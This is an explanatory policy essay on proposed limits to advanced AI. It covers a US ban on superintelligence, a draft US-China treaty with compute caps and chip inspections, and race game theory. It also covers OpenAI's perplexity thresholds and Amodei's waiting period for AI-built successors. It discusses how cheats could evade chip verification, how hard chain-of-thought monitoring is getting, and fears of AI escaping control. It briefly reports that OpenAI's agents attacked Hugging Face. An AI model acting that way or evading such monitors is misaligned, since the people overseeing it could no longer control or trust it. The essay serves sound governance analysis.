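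Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. These permits resemble the licences Aguirre proposed, but their computation threshold is a hundredth of his training cap.

Congress has considered a higher threshold before. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to create a federal testing programme, set the threshold for an "advanced" system at 10^26 operations and let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition by rule. Changing the definition by rule would make it easier to keep up with algorithmic progress, but it would also give one official considerable power over which companies the law covered, and companies would lobby that official.

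### Penalties and proof

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, the prison term applies to certain company decision-makers and to people acting outside any company, so a junior programmer at OpenAI would probably not be at risk. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. They could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

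These penalties are severe enough to frighten the largest companies, which could treat the $500 fines in California's dismissal law as a minor expense. They also raise the standard of proof, because to imprison an executive, prosecutors would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that a system was superintelligent or displayed a banned trait. In a plutonium case, a laboratory could measure what the defendant had and how much, but here each side would presumably call computer scientists who disagreed about whether the system might be able to disempower humanity.

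The US Constitution also requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence invites similar guesswork about machines that don't exist yet. But the court accepted that laws may apply loose standards of risk to what a defendant actually did. The bill would be easier to defend in a case about a real model with documented abilities, particularly if prosecutors relied on one of the six listed traits.

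Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. AI developers often cannot predict which abilities a large training run will produce, so an executive who approved one might be reckless even if nobody wanted the system to have a banned trait. The sponsors would probably say the law is meant to work this way, because someone who cannot rule out creating a machine capable of destroying humanity should not start the training run.

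However, the bill gives executives a reason to avoid thorough tests for dangerous abilities, because the results could be used as evidence to send them to prison. Without tests, they can more easily claim to have been unaware of the risk, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The bill would work better if companies could report a dangerous result promptly without facing prosecution for it.

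Once it existed, the department could avoid much of this difficulty by refusing to approve a system. The company would then have to challenge the refusal in court, where judges usually ask only whether an agency acted lawfully and had good reasons. No jury would have to agree on what superintelligence means. Criminal trials would mainly be for companies that hid a project or defied an order, and ordinary evidence can prove concealment. The definition matters most during the pause, when no functioning department would exist to apply it.

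### Supporters and opponents

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who expects superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly and doesn't want anyone to take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind employee speaking only for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees know the technology well, but the views of the few who chose to speak don't show what most of their colleagues believe.

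The sponsors also argue that AI should be regulated as other industries are. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments, based on how much risk they are willing to take, "is not how this works in any other industry". Drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine, and power companies need a licence to run a nuclear reactor. This is a good reply to Schlangen's complaint that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they had done, since the law already forbids people to keep nerve gas in a garage, even if they have never hurt anyone. The comparison is weaker for the ban on superintelligence itself, because regulators of medicines and reactors can measure what they regulate and usually have a way to approve it.

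According to Roll Call, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. If he is right, stopping would give the advantage to a rival government that might use it without restraint. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence, but the American pause would begin before any other country had agreed to a ban. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to the United States pausing first. The objection is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence would escape any government's control, because it would then be a disaster for the winner too.

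Some who share the sponsors' worries have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the risk seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president.

### The British bill

A bill in the United Kingdom would also ban superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes both bills to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. One backer of the British bill, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls superintelligent AI a threat to national security and argues that Britain cannot be "truly sovereign" if it allows anyone to develop it. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

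A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but its American parent could move the work to California. A superintelligent system built in America or China could threaten Britain as much as one built in London, and British law could not prevent it. Sovereignty is therefore an awkward argument for a national ban. The ban would be more useful as an example to other countries, or as a step towards an international agreement, than as protection.

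### Data centres and local votes

Sanders had already tried to slow AI with a bill to pause the construction of data centres, which he announced in March 2026 with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The sponsors presented it as a way to allow time for strong federal rules during an energy crisis, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Local voters have had more success in restricting data centres. About 45 measures were on ballots in the November elections, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results are poor evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. A developer that offered quieter cooling and paid for its own power supply might satisfy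 most of them. A town can also keep data centres out of only its own area, although enough refusals would make computing power more expensive everywhere.

### Prospects for 2027

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Landes reports that the Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Common Dreams reports that the sponsors had called for Democrats to make the bill a top priority if the party won. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, responded to the results by calling for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

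A Democratic majority would not be enough to pass the bill. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto anything that passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Landes points out that some Democrats may also hesitate to vote for 20-year prison sentences.

Casar has therefore proposed a smaller step, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. He suggested it in an interview released on 11 November, which Schlangen quotes. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill. But that bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so the difficult drafting still has to be done.

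A ban on recursive self-improvement would be a task restriction, because it would reserve AI research for people. But it would have the same aim as a development restriction, which is to prevent machines that nobody can control. Congress could forbid AI systems from designing or starting a large training run unless a person had reviewed the plan. This rule would be easier to define than superintelligence, and inspectors could check records of who approved what. It would also share a weakness with other human-in-the-loop requirements, because a researcher who approves hundreds of machine-written experiments a day may understand very few of them. If METR's estimate is right, AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, so a company that insisted on careful human review would risk falling behind one that didn't.

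## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The Sanders and Casar bill would require the US government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement, with fifteen articles and a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The drafters argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, but acknowledge that the political will for one does not yet exist.

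The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, keep registers of chips and propose changes to the limits. Other countries would join over time, and the drafters expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in nearly all of them.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which resembles one half of the American bill's definition. Any unauthorized development that exceeded the numerical limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a system met the definition, and courts would not have to compare machines with people. But the law would also treat a developer who trained a large but harmless model without authorization as having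 gambled with humanity's survival.

### Limits on training

The draft sets its limits in training operations:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

The main cap is a thousandth of Aguirre's and a tenth of the level at which the American bill's pause would begin. DeepSeek V3, which that pause would not cover, took about three times as much computation as the draft allows. The drafters chose a low cap because nobody knows how large models must be to become dangerous, and because they wanted to leave a margin for algorithmic progress.

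Companies could keep running their existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, and the drafters accept that nobody could stop people from using them.

A developer training a model in the middle band would have to submit its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. It would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An American company training a model for American hospitals might therefore need China's consent. The technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, but either government could veto an exemption.

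### Finding and counting the chips

These limits would work only if inspectors knew where the chips were. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, though they might have to move small clusters to a larger site. Each government would register the location, type and serial numbers of its chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

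Authorities would begin with owners' reports and check them against manufacturers' sales records. They could spot the largest sites by satellite, from their size, waste heat and power lines. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, as much as a small city. A thousand need 0.7 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Investigators would rely more on informers, physical searches and interviews with technicians to find clusters this small.

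Scher and colleagues calculated how fast clusters of different sizes could reach the cap, and proposed dates by which authorities should have found them:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text is stricter than this timetable, giving governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. Even the slower timetable may be optimistic. The drafters think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if there were only 100,000 and investigators traced 99 per cent of them, the remaining 1,000 chips could break the cap in less than two weeks.

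However, a model can exceed the cap and still be far from superintelligence, as DeepSeek V3 is. At the same speed, 1,000 hidden chips would need about 16 years to match Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4. With today's methods, a small secret cluster would therefore violate the treaty but probably not cause a catastrophe. It would become much more dangerous if someone found a far more efficient way to train.

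New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to work there too. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

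Counting declared chips requires no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Timing a chip's responses to signals could eventually verify its location, as in Aguirre's scheme. But each chip would be identified by a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device respond in its place.

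### Detecting a large training run

Once inspectors have counted the chips in a data centre, they need to know what the chips are doing, since running an old model is legal but training a large new one is not. In one method, the operator declares every job and the computing time it took, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the declarations. They then add up the unexplained time and work out whether it would be enough for an illegal training run.

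This would take very complete records. At the speed assumed in the table, reaching the cap takes about 281,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour is one chip-hour). A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of them. If the operator spread the run over a year, that share would rise to more than 99.6 per cent. Rerunning jobs could also expose military or commercial secrets, so it would have to be done in a data centre that both governments trusted.

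Inspectors could instead slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a finished model need to send little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else, which would stop them from joining a larger training run. But 128 chips could reach the draft's cap by themselves in about three months, so inspectors would need smaller groups or additional checks.

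The lead times vary widely:

| Method | When it could be ready |
|---|---|
| Visits, counting and cameras | Immediately |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Soon, with minor changes to existing equipment |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then time to fit it |
| Controls built into chips that could resist covert state tampering | Two to five years of research, then more time to make new chips or refit old ones |

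The first three estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, who expect most other methods to need years of research. The last comes from a 2024 study cited by the treaty's drafters, who knew of no significant progress since. Until such controls exist, the draft relies on on-site inspectors. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Why research is harder to police

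Algorithmic progress would steadily weaken the controls on chips. The drafters cite an estimate that it cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Sixteen chips now take two years to reach the cap. After four years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

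The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Once the technical body classified a line of research as prohibited, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Such research needs much less equipment than a frontier training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. That is below the draft's 16-chip limit, so nobody would have had to declare the equipment. A discovery may amount to a few lines of code, which a researcher can memorize and carry across a border.

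Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the people running a secret project would eventually want a bigger cluster, which inspectors could find more easily. It also helps inspectors that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but he calls this figure speculative.

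### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research, ranked within four groups by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments could use both immediately, along with interviews of researchers. He suggests modelling rewards for whistleblowers on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Organizations could also have several employees sign statements that no forbidden research was under way, which would be cheap but would do little against a determined cheat.

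Organizations that used to develop AI would still employ many of the people best able to break the rules. Scher favours automated review for these organizations, in which an AI system reads their code and reports only suspected violations, so that inspectors do not see their trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that all the code was reviewed and that nobody had tricked the AI system. They could also check training runs on declared chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory could still discover a new method, but it would then struggle to use it on a large cluster.

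Some of the other methods are very intrusive. Inspectors might oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers, or researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Police could run sting operations, and officials could use polygraphs, although scientists have not shown that these are reliable for screening. Scher ranks stings, polygraphs and secure rooms low, but puts the monitoring software third of twelve methods for declared organizations. He warns that without safeguards governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The treaty's drafters reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom, but only someone who expects superintelligence soon would find this reassuring.

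Secret data centres are the biggest gap that Scher and colleagues admit in their draft. A project could use one to test ideas and run AI systems that do the research, so it would no longer need the rare experts whom investigators plan to watch. When the draft was written, existing models did not seem capable of advancing AI research much, so the drafters concentrated on preventing new training. That assumption now looks doubtful, given METR's view that the use of AI in research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would probably also have to require monitoring of what existing models are doing, which the drafters expected to involve more invasive controls.

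### States that refuse, cheat or leave

Members would not normally sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that stayed out of the agreement. Those countries could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use. Given credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

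The drafters cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that stating the threat of force openly makes it a better deterrent and allows limits on how force is used. The attacker would have to explain publicly what would end the operation and could not annex territory.

A country that never signed has not agreed to any of this. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how early a threatened state may act. Training a model is far from an armed attack in the usual sense. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a nuclear war. The case for such strikes depends on the drafters' view that a single superintelligence outside the agreement is as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

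The draft has a different weakness if one of its two leading members, the United States or China, is suspected of cheating. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the threat to resume development if it caught the other cheating.

A country could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that had decided to try to build superintelligence before its rivals would be unlikely to meet that condition. Even after leaving, a country would remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

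The agreement has no expiry date, and the drafters think the halt might last decades. They suggest ending it once researchers have a years-long record of success in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. These conditions appear in the commentary but not in the treaty's articles. Since amendments need consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in force after the other decided it was safe to proceed.

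### The race objection

The most common objection to a halt is that a state that stops may lose to one that does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument before criticizing it. On this argument, AGI may be possible soon, and whoever controls it first could use it to speed up research, industry and weapons development, and might gain enough advantage to dominate every other country. If the winner were a dictatorship, it could end free elections everywhere, perhaps permanently. So if a rival is racing, or is likely to, a country has to race as well.

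Supporters of racing add that delay postpones cures and economic growth, and that safety researchers learn most from the most advanced systems. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The treaty's drafters themselves estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

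Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as a game between two countries, in which higher scores are better:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, country A scores higher by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if B stops and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and score 2 each, although they would each have scored 3 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

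Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these scores make a race look too safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next arrives. A race also creates dangers that alignment would not remove. A country that expected to lose might attack first, and AI that could locate nuclear submarines might make governments fear losing their ability to retaliate. The two philosophers therefore reduce the score for a race between both countries from 2 to 1. But 1 is still higher than 0, so based on the scores alone, each country should still race.

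They also doubt that the prize is as large as racers believe. A small lead may not bring domination, and a rival could steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres. Most importantly, they argue that a country can use cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, to influence whether its rival races. Announcing a race makes the rival more likely to join in.

Their tables leave out the possibility that a catastrophe would be worse than losing. To include it, suppose that a disaster scores −10 for both countries and that two racers are twice as likely to cause one as a single racer, because neither dares to slow down. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning. Country A's average scores are then:

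| Outcome | No risk | Risk of 5% with one racer, 10% with two | Risk of 10% with one racer, 20% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Only B races | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last column, for example, A has a 90 per cent chance of scoring 4 and a 10 per cent chance of scoring −10 if it races alone, so its average score is 2.6.

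At the lower level of risk, A should still race whatever B does. At the higher level, A should stop if B stops, because it would get 3 rather than 2.6, but race if B races, because it would get −0.4 rather than −1. Neither country would then want to break a halt that it trusted the other to keep. To stop, A would need to be more than 60 per cent confident that B would stop too. Inspections could give A that confidence, which is the best argument for putting so much effort into verification.

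At the lower level of risk, inspections would not be enough, because A would gain 0.3 by breaking the halt even if it knew that B was keeping it. The treaty would also need penalties larger than that gain. If B was certain to race, A would do better to stop only if the risk exceeded about 14 per cent with one racer and 29 per cent with two. Below those levels, A would do better to race, because if it stopped, it would give up its own chance of winning and still share in any disaster B caused.

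These numbers are illustrative, and a government that considered foreign domination as bad as extinction would race at much higher risk. But they show that racing is irrational only for a country that thinks the danger is fairly high and can trust its rival to stop. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers it essential to stop dictatorships from using AI to dominate the world, but still advises that a US government project remain ready to abandon the race if it cannot build AGI safely.

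### Nuclear, chemical and biological treaties

The draft's main model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. It has 191 members, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and tested one in 2006. The treaty is usually considered a success because most countries never built any, but the drafters could not accept even one country building superintelligence. Inspectors also have an easier job with nuclear weapons, because building them requires uranium or plutonium, which can be measured, and skills that fade without practice.

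Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, yet international investigators later blamed its forces for further chemical attacks. The convention has worked better for declared weapons than for hidden ones, and a treaty on AI chips would probably have the same difficulty with hidden chips.

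The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Members review it every five years and exchange information voluntarily. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose secrets without catching cheats. Biological research is the closest parallel to research on AI methods, because a small team can do it with ordinary equipment that also has legitimate uses. The convention's record suggests that a research ban without inspections would not stop a determined government.

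### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This human-in-the-loop requirement covers one military task and includes no inspections. The two governments have not agreed on any limit to AI training, and Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence wins is an argument for racing to build it.

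Scher and colleagues suggest reaching a treaty in stages. The two governments could first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. They could then set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. Caps and inspections would come only later. The early steps would not require either country to stop anything, so they could be worthwhile even for governments that intended to keep racing.

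The two countries could also begin joint research on verification before agreeing on what to limit. Some of the technology might take five years to develop, so if they started the research only when they wanted a treaty, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips.

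## Ceilings and waiting periods proposed by AI developers

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would halt the most advanced AI development, perhaps for decades. On 30 November 2026 two leading American developers published proposals that would let development continue. OpenAI called for ceilings on AI's abilities, though the ceilings could rise over time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a law requiring companies to wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

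Support for slowing AI development had been growing inside the industry for months. Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter on the pace of development in July. On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Six days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

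### OpenAI's limit relative to people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers agree to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding, even if it shared human aims perfectly. The limits could rise as safety methods improved or people became more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

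Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised the possibility of limiting the growth of frontier capabilities to an agreed rate per year. That limit would only slow progress, whereas the new proposal could stop it, because a developer without adequate safeguards would have to stay below the threshold until it had them. Each threshold would be a moratorium that ended when developers met a safety standard, but OpenAI has not named anyone to judge whether they had met it.

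The first standard would concern monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely partly on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki would hold development at the first limit until researchers reached a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

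OpenAI says it decided on its September pause without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards, and that pausing came at "a real competitive cost". Shared limits would spare a cautious company that disadvantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

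### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose two models are given "The defendant" and have to predict the next three words, which are "pleaded not guilty". For simplicity, each word counts as one token.

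| Actual next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| pleaded | 12.5% | 25% |
| not | 25% | 62.5% |
| guilty | 50% | 80% |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

Model A's probabilities multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so on average A was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Model B's probabilities multiply to 1/8, so B was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.39 for A and 0.69 for B, with lower values being better.

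In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's own scores, which it measures on internal computer code held back from training. The perplexities below assume that he used natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What models could do at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | Reason usefully step by step (GPT-4) |
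| 0.76 | 2.14 | Produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

Perplexity has two advantages over the measures in earlier proposals. A compute threshold allows more capable models as training methods improve, while perplexity reflects those improvements directly. Developers can also often predict before a large training run whether a model's perplexity would cross a limit, which they usually can't do for a specific ability such as hacking. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final score on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

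### Why the score is hard to turn into a limit

Pachocki himself lists four problems. The most serious is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training to reason at length makes a model far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set at a score slightly better than GPT-4's would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2 and nearly all the progress in between.

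Developers also train and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and they divide text into tokens differently. If model A's developer treated "not guilty" as a single token, A would have two tokens to predict, each with a probability of 12.5 per cent. Its perplexity would rise from 4 to 8 without any change in its predictions. Measuring the score per character instead of per token would fix the token problem, but companies would still need a common test text. OpenAI's own code would be hard to use for this because outsiders can't see it, and if OpenAI published it, developers could train on it.

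Some of any text is unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in intelligence. A limit of 0.70 might then allow far more capable models than a limit of 0.72, or only slightly more capable ones, and regulators could not tell which in advance.

Pachocki also cautions that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It is also a poor guide to how a system compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small language models of the time beat people at predicting the next token, which is the skill perplexity measures. OpenAI would therefore need other tests to decide how far ahead of people a system was.

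Perplexity could still be useful as an early warning, particularly for new pretraining methods discovered by AI, which Pachocki thinks could arrive in large numbers as soon as 2027. But he has not proposed a figure for the first limit or a date for adopting it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI has published a measure and asked the industry to agree on a limit. No other developer has released comparable scores, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

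### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*: companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that he says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree.

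His first essay proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their AI companies coordinate on standards and pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five principles:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
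| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts get roughly the same access as employees, so they can check safety practices from inside |
| Speed limit | Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones |
| Pacing | Companies may not train or deploy increasingly capable systems until they meet matching safety standards |

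The second and fifth principles would amount to a permit scheme, a stronger restriction than the essay's term "pacing" might suggest. The fifth also resembles OpenAI's thresholds, but Amodei wants a statute, while OpenAI's post mentions only shared standards. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had complied with the federal law.

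### How a waiting period would work

The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it. During that time, a company could not use the new model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. This would give people a chance to study the model first. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

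A fixed waiting period slows AI research more as the research gets faster. Suppose AI eventually does all the work and each model can build a better one in 30 days. Without a wait, a company would go through about twelve generations a year. A 14-day wait would cut that to about eight, and a 90-day wait to about three. The effect is much smaller while people still do much of the research, because they can keep working during the wait with the help of older models.

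Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model built by his research group, the AI Futures Project. The delays are medians, and he stresses that they are highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
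| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If the law did not define that phrase, a company could divide one large advance into several small ones and claim that none was significant. To prevent this, regulators would need to compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait, not with the one released a month earlier.

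### Anthropic's trial and training delay

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

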